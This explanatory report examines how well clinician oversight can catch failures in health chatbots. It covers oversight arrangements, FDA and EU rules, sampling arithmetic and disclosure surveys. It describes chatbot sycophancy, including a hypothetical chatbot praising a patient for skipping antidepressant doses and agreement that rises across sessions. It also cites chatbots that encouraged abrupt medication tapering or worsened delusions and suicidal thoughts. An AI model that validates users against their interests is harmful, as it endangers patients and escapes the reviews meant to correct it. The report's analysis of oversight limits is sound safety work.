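# What clinician supervision of conversational AI can and cannot catch

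## What it means for a clinician to supervise a patient's chatbot

Clinician supervision of conversational AI means that a doctor, psychologist, nurse or other licensed professional keeps some watch over what a chatbot tells a patient and steps in when something goes wrong. A chatbot is an AI system that a patient writes or speaks to. It is usually built on a large language model, which is software that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to produce fluent replies. OpenAI reports that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites that figure and points out that consumer health chatbots often reach people with no professional in between.

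A hypothetical woman with depression sees a psychologist every second Tuesday and takes sertraline, an antidepressant that her family doctor prescribes. She also writes to a chatbot for half an hour every night. In the first week she complains to it that she is tired. A few nights later she mentions that she has skipped some doses, and the chatbot praises her for listening to her body. By the second Thursday she has stopped taking the drug. Liu and Liu cite case reports of chatbots that encouraged users to taper psychiatric medication abruptly or to discount professional advice, which may raise the risk of withdrawal or relapse. Whether the woman's psychologist could catch this depends first on what the psychologist can see.

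### Four arrangements

If the woman uses a general-purpose chatbot on her own phone, the psychologist knows only what she chooses to mention on Tuesday. Many such exchanges fall outside HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which generally applies only to health care organisations and their business associates. The psychologist can learn more only by asking, and the American Psychological Association's *Discussing AI use in therapy* advises clinicians on how to raise the subject.

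A chatbot that a clinic provides can send the psychologist a weekly summary, a symptom score, or an alert when the software detects talk of suicide. The psychologist then sees what the program has selected, and a program that looks for suicidal language will miss a mention of skipped tablets. Summaries can also be wrong. A 2025 evaluation of clinical summaries by language models, cited by Liu and Liu, found invented content in 1.47% of them and clinically significant omissions in 3.45%. These rates come from structured summarising tasks and may not apply to open-ended conversation. Omissions are harder for a supervisor to notice than inventions, because nothing in the summary shows that something is missing.

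Some services let the clinician read full transcripts afterwards. A psychologist who opens the right night's transcript and reads it closely can find everything the woman wrote, including about the doses she skipped. But half an hour a night adds up to seven hours of conversation a fortnight, and by the time the psychologist reads the chatbot's replies, they have already had their effect on her.

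The closest supervision happens during the conversation. A clinician who approves each reply before the chatbot sends it could have stopped the praise for skipped doses. A clinician who only watches can step in after a bad reply but cannot take it back. Both arrangements require someone to be awake and attentive whenever the patient wants to write, which removes much of a chatbot's appeal. Nicholas Jacobson, who ran a clinical trial of a therapy chatbot under human monitoring, says in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* that oversight takes resources, and that dropping it lets a chatbot serve more people at a lower price.

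### Terms

A *human in the loop* is a person who checks each AI output, ideally before it takes effect. *Clinical AI in Radiology* gives the usual clinical example, a radiologist who reviews and edits AI output before it enters the patient's record. A *human on the loop* lets the AI act by itself, but watches its overall performance and examines selected cases. For example, a clinic might let its chatbot answer patients all night and have a nurse read the flagged conversations in the morning. By these definitions, a clinician is in the loop only when approving each reply. A clinician who receives summaries, alerts or later transcripts is on the loop, and the woman with a private chatbot has no clinician in either role. People often use the terms more loosely. Jacobson wants a human "in the loop" of every mental health chatbot for now, but adds that the nature of the loop can vary.

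*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. It leads to errors of commission, such as prescribing a wrong dose because the software proposed it, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a dangerous drug combination because the software gave no warning. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes a related effect called automation complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly because it is highly reliable. A clinician who rarely sees an error may become less vigilant and miss the few that occur.

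*Alert fatigue* occurs when people who receive many warnings, most of little use, pay less and less attention to them. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* reports that intensive care staff may face more than 1,000 alarms in a shift. A nurse facing that many may silence an alarm that signals a failing heart. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The praise for skipped sertraline is an example.

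### Who asks for oversight

Official demands for clinician oversight fit the software that clinicians use much better than the chatbots that patients use. The clearest example comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. A 2016 statute excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the conditions for that exclusion. One condition is that a health professional must be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software. The clinician's own review is therefore part of what exempts the makers of these products from device regulation.

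That guidance has two gaps that matter for a patient's chatbot, and the law firm Covington identifies both in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). FDA says independent review may be impossible when a decision is time-critical, but leaves unclear which decisions those are. The guidance also covers only software for health professionals, not tools for patients.

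In November 2025, FDA's outside advisers discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot that would give therapy at home to adults with major depression who are not currently in therapy. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), they wanted a professional to evaluate the patient thoroughly before prescribing it, including for medical conditions that can cause psychiatric symptoms. They wanted the patient and professional to agree beforehand on a plan in case symptoms escalate. They also wanted the prescriber to have access to information about the patient's use of the device, which resembles the arrangement with summaries and alerts. When discussing children and adolescents, they added that the prescribing physician could review data from the device. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair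 said at the outset that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, a category that includes the chatbot on the woman's phone.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It describes an approach that would grade a product partly by how independently it acts, from offering information, to acting under supervision, to acting fully autonomously. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's summary, says that the paper is not guidance and proposes no change of policy. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the US market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

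The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about who supervises. A hospital that deploys a high-risk AI system must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, adds that these overseers need the technical means to adapt the system or switch it off. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* finds that this leaves clinicians exposed, because they are accountable for overseeing a system that the developer designs and the institution deploys, and they often cannot verify the instructions for its use. The duty also applies only to deployers, so a hospital that never offered the woman her chatbot does not have to assign anyone to oversee it.

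The World Health Organization's (WHO's) general principles for AI in health care include human autonomy, transparency, accountability, inclusiveness and safety, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*. Professional bodies have addressed chatbots directly. Alison Darcy, who founded the chatbot company Woebot Health, writes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume that the WHO, the American Psychological Association, the American Psychiatric Association and the American Medical Association are calling for more clinical oversight and a human in the loop. The American Psychological Association's November 2025 health advisory told the public not to use chatbots as a substitute for care from a qualified professional.

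Darcy also lists a growing set of state laws, including California's SB 243 and Illinois's HB 1806. The Illinois law, from August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may not let AI conduct therapeutic communication with clients, and they may use AI-generated treatment plans only if they review and approve them. The law therefore requires a human in the loop in the strict sense for therapy, and it rules out the supervised therapy chatbot that FDA's advisers were imagining.

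### The case for clinician review

Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, makes the most categorical case for supervision in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume, arguing that a human being must always be in the loop. AI has not been shown to evaluate its own workings without bias, he argues, so people outside it must judge its results. He also knows of no evaluation of real outcomes showing that AI is safe and effective in mental health care. Jacobson, whose own trial had strong results, also thinks supervision is necessary for now, but on narrower grounds. A clinician who reviews the interactions can intervene in a crisis, correct errors and connect information from the chatbot to the rest of the patient's care. Without a clinician, he thinks, the risks of harmful replies, undetected suicidality and unhealthy dependence are "currently unacceptably high". He wants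 regulators to relax the requirement as evidence of safety accumulates.

Another reason is that clinicians know things that are not in the chat. Mondaq's *The AI Chatbot Is In* reports that FDA's advisers worried a chatbot without professional oversight could miss cues that a person would notice. The psychologist in the example may remember what happened the last time this patient came off her medication. A licensed professional can also take steps that a chatbot cannot, such as telephoning the family doctor, and answers to a licensing board for failing to take them.

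Patients seem to want clinician supervision. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary. That survey concerned AI in endoscopy, where a doctor is present anyway, so it is weak evidence about what people want from a chatbot they use without a doctor present.

### The case against relying on it

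*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *BMJ*, 2026) argues that clinician review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors and cannot serve as a failsafe for patients. In its example, an endocrinologist scans a thyroid nodule and judges it a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output may lead to unnecessary and harmful care, but a doctor who overrides it has to document the decision, reassure the patient, justify skipping the biopsy, and face liability if the tool turns out to be right. According to the article, the FDA, the EU and the WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. It argues that this recommendation rests on a "fragile assumption" that people already at the limits of their time and attention can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software.

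*The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* summarizes the article's other reasons: clinicians make hundreds of decisions a day, most lack the technical and statistical training to understand the systems, and generative AI can produce fluent explanations that hide factual errors. The last reason matters particularly for chatbots, because fluent text is all a supervisor has to judge by. The remedies are institutional: multidisciplinary governance committees, ongoing audits, interfaces that make outputs easier to verify, and rules that keep legal liability from falling entirely on frontline physicians.

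Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, similarly call human-in-the-loop oversight more symbolic reassurance than substantive protection. Lawton and colleagues (2024) warn of the legal risk in the title of their paper, *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. A policy expert interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* compared the arrangement to a soccer team that sends everyone off the field except the goalkeeper. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that by October 2026 provider groups were pressing the FDA to make technology companies responsible for these products, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

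The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price goes furthest, arguing in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) that physicians are poorly prepared to carry the burden of final responsibility. He would give them clear, limited roles for as long as they stay in the loop. In the long run, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants developers to test systems with minimal clinician oversight and experts to audit random samples once the products are in use. A reviewer may also make things worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can outperform humans assisted by the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks, though such tasks do not capture the breadth of clinical practice.

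Part of this dispute is empirical. Hank Greely, a law professor writing in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume, would require a human until solid evidence shows that, for some uses and some patients, AI does as well or better without one. FDA's advisers similarly suggested that trials may need to show that an autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement. Trials will not settle the rest of the dispute, which is about who should answer for a failure.

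In the *BMJ* article's thyroid case, the endocrinologist has examined the patient, has an independent opinion, and sees the AI's output before anyone acts on it. A psychologist who supervises a chatbot usually has none of these advantages, because the output goes to the patient first.

### The chain behind every catch

For supervision to catch a problem in a patient's conversations, five things have to happen. The conversation must be visible to the clinician. Someone, or some program, must select it for attention. The reader must notice the problem, and must judge it harmful. Then someone must act in time. The chance of a catch is the product of the five chances, each taken on the condition that the earlier steps succeeded:

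P(catch) = P(visible) × P(selected) × P(noticed) × P(judged harmful) × P(action in time)

If each of the five steps succeeds four times in five, the whole chain succeeds about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If any step never succeeds, the chain always fails, however reliable the other steps are.

If the woman on sertraline uses a private chatbot, her psychologist won't know about the conversation unless she brings it up. With alerts, the psychologist will see her remark about the tablets only if the software selects it. With full transcripts, the psychologist may open the wrong night's conversation, mistake the praise for ordinary encouragement, or notice it but decide that a few missed doses are a matter for the family doctor. Even a psychologist who gets all of that right on Tuesday morning finds out five days after the patient stopped taking the drug, and still has to reach the doctor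 who prescribes it.

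## How much a sample of conversations can reveal

In periodic review, a clinician reads some past conversations at intervals. The two steps that matter most are selecting a conversation in which something went wrong and noticing the problem. Simple arithmetic shows how often both will happen.

### The chance of catching a rare failure

Suppose, for illustration, that some failure occurs in a share p of a chatbot's conversations. A clinician reads n conversations, picked at random, and recognises the failure with probability r when it is there. Each review then catches a failure with probability pr and comes up empty with probability 1 − pr. All n reviews come up empty with probability (1 − pr)^n, so

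P(at least one catch) = 1 − (1 − pr)^n

Veterinary epidemiologists use the same formula to judge whether testing a sample of cattle would have revealed an infection. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) reviewed methods for showing that a herd or country is free of an infection, a task they describe as quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". In their version, p is the lowest prevalence the programme is meant to detect, and r is the sensitivity of the test.

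Take a failure that occurs in one conversation in 500. That may sound negligible, but expected failures equal volume times failure rate, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out. A service with 100,000 conversations a month would produce 200 of them every month. These are the chances of catching at least one:

| Conversations read | Reader recognises every failure (r = 1) | Reader recognises 30% (r = 0.3) |
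|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.5% | 3% |
| 600 | 70% | 30% |
| 1,500 | 95% | 59% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

A clinic that reads fifty conversations a month needs two and a half years to reach 1,500 and more than eight years to reach 5,000. By then the developer has probably changed the underlying model, so the early reviews apply to a product that no longer exists. At ten minutes each, 1,500 reviews take 250 hours. The 30% figure is an assumption, but experiments on clinicians who check AI output have measured such rates.

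More common failures can be detected by reading far fewer conversations. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculated how many records of AI agents working through test tasks they would have to check to rule out, with 95% confidence, a flaw affecting 5% or more of the records. Assuming that human readers find 80% of flaws and an automated scanner finds 50%, they would need to read about 75 records by hand or scan about 120. Their 5% threshold is 25 times the rate in the example above.

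Finding one failure in a sample also doesn't establish how common failures are. Someone who finds one in fifty conversations might report a rate of 2%, ten times the true rate in this example. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* warns of the same mistake in animal health. If every test is negative, prevalence is probably below the chosen threshold, but one positive test does not show that prevalence is above it.

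### What a clean sample rules out

Most small reviews will find nothing, and the clinician then has to decide how reassuring that is. Assume a perfect reader and ask which failure rate would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in their series of operations.

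If a reader finds no failures in fifty conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. If the reader recognises only a share r of failures, the upper limit becomes 3/(nr), where n is the number of conversations read. For fifty conversations and an r of 0.3, that is 20%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drug trials, where a report of no harms has to be judged by how thoroughly the investigators looked and for how long.

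In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, a system made by Doctronic renews drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) describes the contract's three phases. Physicians check each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it is made, and then review 5–10% of cases each month. If they found no serious errors in the first 250 patients, then by the rule of three, serious errors could still affect up to 1.2% of patients. Finding none in all 1,250 would lower that limit to 0.24%, still slightly above one in 500.

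About three months into Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that firm conclusions needed more time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, and that 10% of cases would be checked in the second. For 1,000 patients, that would be about 100 reviews. Even if those reviews found no problems, the true rate could be as high as 3%, which supports waiting for more data. A prescription renewal is a single decision that a physician can approve or reject, so it is easier to check than an open conversation.

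Some statisticians think the rule ignores too much relevant information. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that an analyst should combine the clean sample with everything else known about the risk, and that deliberately pessimistic limits can cause problems in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. A clinic could reasonably follow this advice if the developer had already tested the same chatbot on thousands of similar conversations, but tests on short, single conversations would be poor evidence about the risk to a patient who writes every night.

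### Finding a faulty service and finding a harmed patient

The detection formula does not include the total number of conversations in the service. If a chatbot gives the same wrong advice to one user in 500, reviewing 1,500 randomly chosen conversations will probably expose it, whether the service holds a hundred thousand conversations a month or ten million. Reviewers need to find only one affected conversation, and once the developer corrects the fault, patients whose conversations nobody read benefit too.

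A single patient who is coming to harm is much harder to find. Suppose the signs appear in only four of a service's 100,000 monthly conversations, all of them hers. A random sample of 1,500, or 1.5%, has about a 6% chance (1 − 0.985⁴) of including any of the four, and a reader who recognises 30% of failures would find her less than 2% of the time. Her chance of being found depends on the share of her own conversations that someone reads. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) reports that an audit of a random 10% of items catches at least one bad item more than 99% of the time when there are fifty, but only 10% of the time when there is one.

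Estimating how often a model fails can take far fewer responses than finding the prompts that make it fail. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes an experiment that ran each prompt in a safety benchmark through a model called Qwen, first five times and then up to 150 times. The share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that had produced at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. If each prompt stood for a patient, a supervisor would have known the overall failure rate after five rounds but missed about half of the patients affected.

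Meletis and colleagues explain that in animal health programmes, where an infection is absent, the aim is to show that a whole area is free of it, and sampling suits that. Where the infection is still circulating, the aim is to tell infected herds from healthy ones, and the method they describe for this requires regular tests of every participating herd. Similarly, a clinic that wants to find individual patients in trouble has to look at something from each patient.

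A psychologist with few patients is only slightly better placed than a large service. The woman on sertraline has fourteen sessions between appointments. If she mentions skipped doses in one of them and her psychologist reads two at random, the psychologist has a one in seven chance of seeing the remark.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes random selection, independent conversations and a constant chance of recognition. Meletis and colleagues list similar assumptions for disease surveillance, including a perfect test and an equal chance that each animal is tested, and say these usually do not hold.

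A sample is not random when patients choose which conversations to share, or when a clinician opens the most recent ones. If patients hold back embarrassing conversations, and those with a failure are half as likely as others to reach the clinician, the clinician has to review about twice as many to have the same chance of finding a failure. If patients never share conversations with a failure, reviewing more will not find any. A deliberately non-random sample can help find failures, and some supervised chatbots send the riskiest conversations to a human first. The failure rate among those conversations then overstates the rate across the whole service, unless someone corrects for how they were chosen.

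Conversations are not independent when many come from the same people. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard correction, the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of observations from each group, and ρ, usually between 0 and 1, measures how alike observations from the same group are. Dividing the sample size by D gives the equivalent number of independent observations. Suppose a clinic reads 50 conversations from each of 30 patients, and ρ is 0.2. D is then 10.8, so the 1,500 conversations are equivalent to about 139 independent ones, and finding no failures is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2.2%, instead of 0.2%. Stevenson gives typical values of ρ for non-communicable diseases as 0 to 0.05. Even at 0.05, the sample is equivalent to only about 435 independent conversations. Chatbot failures may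 cluster more than that, because a patient who brings up the same mistaken belief every night is likely to get the same bad reply. Reading one conversation from each of 1,500 patients avoids the problem, but reveals almost nothing about how any one patient's conversations develop.

The chance of recognition, r, also varies. The formula works with an average r if failures of every kind turn up at random, but an average can hide a blind spot. A clinician who recognises 60% of dosing errors and no examples of excessive flattery may average 30%. Five thousand reviews would then almost certainly expose the dosing errors but never the flattery. Automated readers have similar gaps. One scanner that Mohl and colleagues tested found an estimated 93% of the records in which a task was open to guessing, but 25% of those with ambiguous instructions about the answer's format. Recognition may also fall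 as the number of conversations to review grows. If r drops from 0.3 to 0.1, a check that needed 5,000 reviews would need 15,000.

A clinic also cannot easily measure its own r. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate requires about 100 confirmed failures. If there is one failure in every 500 conversations, someone would have to screen about 50,000 conversations to find that many.

### Why a trend escapes

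The failures discussed so far can be seen in one conversation, but a gradual change shows only across several. Imagine a patient who has 40 sessions with a chatbot, each with ten replies in which the chatbot can either agree with the patient or push back. The chatbot agrees 51% of the time in the first session, and this rate rises by one percentage point per session to 90% in the last. A clinician who reads sessions 10, 20, 30 and 40 will see, on average, 6, 7, 8 and 9 agreements.

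Written out like that, the trend looks obvious. But those are averages, and ten replies are few enough for the actual counts to scatter widely. The standard error, the typical size of chance variation in an estimate, shows by how much. For the difference between sessions 10 and 20 it is

√(0.6 × 0.4/10 + 0.7 × 0.3/10) ≈ 0.21

or 21 percentage points. The true difference is 10 points, about half a standard error, and the other neighbouring pairs are much the same. About two times in five, session 20 will contain no more agreements than session 10. Even sessions 10 and 40 differ by only about 1.7 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two before they treat a difference as real.

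Comparing the first ten sessions with the last ten gives a very different result. The average rates are 55.5% and 85.5%, each based on 100 replies. The 30-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is nearly five standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance.

That comparison takes five times as much reading, but the amount of reading only partly explains the result. A clinician who read just sessions 1, 2, 39 and 40 would see an average gap of 38 points, or 2.9 standard errors, for the same effort as reading sessions 10, 20, 30 and 40. The clinician would have to keep the early sessions for comparison and count the agreements. Someone who only checks whether each reply is acceptable has no counts to compare, and may find every reply acceptable. A rising count is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove harm, since the patient may have started to be right more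 often.

Hospital researchers plan large samples when they want to detect trends. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* quotes the design of a study of harm to hospitalised children, in which sixteen hospitals each drew ten random admissions every quarter for six years, 3,840 records in all. The researchers expected about 25 adverse events per 100 admissions, and calculated that this sample would give them an 80% chance of detecting a 25% relative fall in that rate. They could pool records across hospitals, but a psychologist looking for a trend in one patient has only that patient's sessions. Control charts, which plot a measure over time against its normal range, make better use of those sessions.

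### The smallest window that shows the failure

How much a reader must see before a failure becomes visible therefore matters as much as how many conversations the reader opens. Hypothetical cases illustrate the range:

| Smallest window | Example |
|---|---|
| One reply | The chatbot states a maximum dose that is too high. |
| One session | Over an evening, the chatbot moves from sympathy about side effects to support for stopping the drug, with no single reply that looks alarming. |
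| Many sessions | The chatbot agrees with the patient slightly more each week, or the patient gradually stops turning to friends. |
| Information outside the chat | The chatbot gives standard advice about ibuprofen to a patient whose blood tests, which it has never seen, show failing kidneys. |

Random review is best at catching the wrong dose, because any reader who knows the correct one can spot the error in a single reply. A sample of isolated replies will miss the drift over an evening, because a reader needs the whole session in order to see it. For a failure that shows only across many sessions, r is zero or close to it when a clinician reads single sessions. If r is zero, the formula gives no chance of catching the failure, however large n is.

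Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that many chatbot risks belong in this group. They imagine a user who gives ten signs of depressive thinking. Within one conversation, these may reflect only curiosity about the subject, but one a week for ten weeks may point to a more serious problem. The long-term effects they list include the loss of skills that people stop practising, which they call invisible in any individual session, and persuasion spread so thinly across sessions that a check of each one misses it. This position paper classifies risks and does not measure how common they are, but its reasoning matches the arithmetic of the 40 sessions.

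Reading more transcripts cannot reveal the problem in the ibuprofen case, because the transcript contains a correct answer to the question the patient asked. The clinician has to compare that answer with the blood results. Mohl and colleagues found the same limit when they deliberately gave AI agents the solutions to their test tasks. The transcripts rarely showed clearly that the agents had them.

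## What reaches the clinician: surveys and health records

Clinicians cannot sample a patient's conversations with a private chatbot, so they learn that the patient uses one only when the patient mentions it or a colleague has written it in the notes. Surveys of patients and clinicians, and one large study of psychiatric records, give a rough idea of how often this happens.

### What patients say they have told

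*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) has the best sample, drawn from a nationally representative US panel. Of the 1,727 people aged 12 to 21 who were invited, 1,009 (58.4%) completed an online questionnaire in November 2025. It asked whether they had ever sought a chatbot's advice about their mental health, which it explained as times when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. About 19.2% of respondents said they had, which is equivalent to about 8 million young people. Among those users, 63.3% had told nobody about it. Users had most often told friends (28.0%), and 16.4% had told a trusted adult, a category that combines parents, teachers and physicians. The share who had told a physician can therefore be no higher than 16.4% and is probably much lower.

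Not all of this nondisclosure matters to a clinician. The survey question covers both a teenager who once asked about exam nerves and one who writes every night, and only 42.8% of users sought such advice at least monthly. But use was more common among young people already seeing clinicians. Of those who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months, 27.7% had used a chatbot for advice. These users were about as likely as other users to have told anyone (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.43 to 2.35), but there were only 54 of them, so the comparison can't exclude a substantial difference in either direction.

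The most direct figures on patients in therapy come from Belgium. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 276 members of the public who used chatbots for this purpose. Of the 111 who were in treatment at the time, 64% had not told their therapist. Among those whose treatment had ended, 88% had not, but most respondents had used chatbots this way for a year or less, so some former patients may have started after their treatment ended. A second sample consisted of 73 applied psychology students who used chatbots the same way. Of the 42 with current or past treatment, 83% had not told their therapist. The researchers recruited the public sample through social media, newspaper articles and lectures, so there is no response rate and the percentages may not hold for Belgian patients in general.

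The result of a European survey is less certain. The Berlin therapy platform It's Complicated surveyed 324 clients and therapy seekers and 300 therapists, and published the results in November 2026. *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI* (Balick, 2026) reports the main result inconsistently. In the headline, six in ten clients who use AI for their mental health are not telling their therapist, but in the text "only six in ten" have told them. Though the same sentence in the text describes most such clients as "flying under the radar", which fits the headline better, the share who had told their therapist could be either 40% or 60%. It's Complicated recruited through an open call for anonymous answers, so this survey has no response rate either.

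In general medicine, Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, surveyed 1,044 Polish adults, reached mostly through Instagram. Of these, 519 had used AI before a medical visit, and 82.5% of those users answered no to the question "Did you tell your physician that you had used AI in this matter?" The survey did not establish that the visits took place, and some respondents had cancelled theirs because the AI's answer suggested they didn't need one. The researchers therefore decline to call 82.5% a rate of non-disclosure.

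These surveys differ too much in their samples and questions to average. Even so, many patients, and perhaps most, probably won't bring up their chatbot with a therapist unprompted.

### What clinicians say they have heard

Surveys of clinicians seem to show the opposite. In April 2026, the American Psychological Association emailed a survey to a random sample of licensed psychologists, and 1,242 completed it, a response rate of 6.3%. The association's release mentions more than 22,000 invitations, but the medical news service epocrates gives more than 19,700, which matches the response rate. According to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, 77% of respondents said their patients used AI for fun, companionship or their mental health, and 35% had patients who used it as an additional therapist.

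Random selection does little to prevent bias in this survey, because 94% of the sample did not respond. Psychologists whose patients talk about chatbots may have been more interested in a questionnaire on the subject. If they were twice as likely as their colleagues to respond, a true share of about 63% would have produced the reported 77%.

Even an accurate 77% would be compatible with widespread silence, because it counts psychologists and not patients. Suppose that each psychologist has ten patients who use chatbots, and that each of the ten has a one in seven chance of mentioning it. The formula for catching a rare failure applies here too, and the chance that a psychologist hears from at least one of them is

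1 − (6/7)^10 ≈ 0.79

So nearly four in five psychologists would know of a patient who uses AI, while six in seven users had said nothing.

The same caution applies to the effects that the psychologists reported. Among those whose patients used AI for therapy or companionship, 68% said these patients felt supported or validated, and 41% said the patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills, according to epocrates. But 36% reported patients who had become dependent on a chatbot, and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions. A psychologist with one patient who had delusions and thirty who felt supported would count towards both the 15% and the 68%, so neither figure gives the share of patients affected.

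*Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) describes a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists. Respondents reported a 49% rise over twelve months in the number of patients using AI for support, and 88% were concerned about the lack of clinical oversight. Newton gives no response rate and does not explain how the society calculated the rise. Practitioners can count only the patients whose AI use they know about, so if more patients mentioned using chatbots, the figure would rise even if actual use had not.

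The therapists in the It's Complicated survey also reported an increase. Balick writes that 72% had heard at least one client talk about using AI for mental health, up from 65% a year earlier. But the platform's previous survey, It's Complicated (2025), included only 80 therapists, compared with 300 in this one, so the seven-point difference is little more than one standard error. The platform also tried to reach a wider group the second time, which makes the two results harder to compare.

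Survey results depend heavily on who is asked. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, a survey of the society's own members, reports that 33.3% of mental health professionals had encountered patients using AI for mental health purposes. That is less than half the American figure for AI use of any kind.

### The Danish health records

Clinical notes have an advantage over surveys because they don't depend on anyone answering a questionnaire. The largest study of such notes comes from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which serve about 1.4 million residents. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients treated there between September 2022 and June 2025 (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*). They searched for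 "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", along with twenty common misspellings, such as "ChatGBT", which they got by asking ChatGPT.

The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen independently judged from the notes whether chatbot use appeared to have contributed to symptoms, then discussed any disagreements until they reached consensus. They identified 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences. Delusions had worsened in 11 of these patients. In six, the chatbot appeared to have worsened suicidal thoughts or the patient had asked it about methods of self-harm. Five patients with eating disorders had used chatbots to fixate on calories. Fewer had worsening mania or used a chatbot compulsively to relieve the intrusive thoughts of obsessive-compulsive disorder.

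The notes also recorded benefits. Use seemed constructive for 32 patients, who learned about their symptoms, sought informal talk therapy, or found company when lonely. Another 20 used chatbots to organise practical tasks. The notes are unlikely to reflect the true balance of harm and benefit among patients, because a psychiatrist has much more reason to record that a chatbot confirmed a patient's belief in being under surveillance than that it helped with a shopping list.

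The Danish count of 38 harmful cases among 54,000 patients, about one in 1,400, is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients. A case was counted only if the patient mentioned the chatbot, a member of staff recorded it in words that the search would find, and the raters judged the consequences harmful. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only "AI" or another company's product. All 126 patients make up 0.23% of those treated, whereas in the survey by McBain and colleagues, 27.7% of the young Americans who had seen a physician about their mental health had used a chatbot for advice. The populations differ in age, country and illness, but a gap of more than a hundredfold suggests that the Danish notes missed most of the use. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study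 of a German outpatient clinic, reports that estimates of such use in clinical populations are largely absent, so nobody can correct the Danish count for what it missed.

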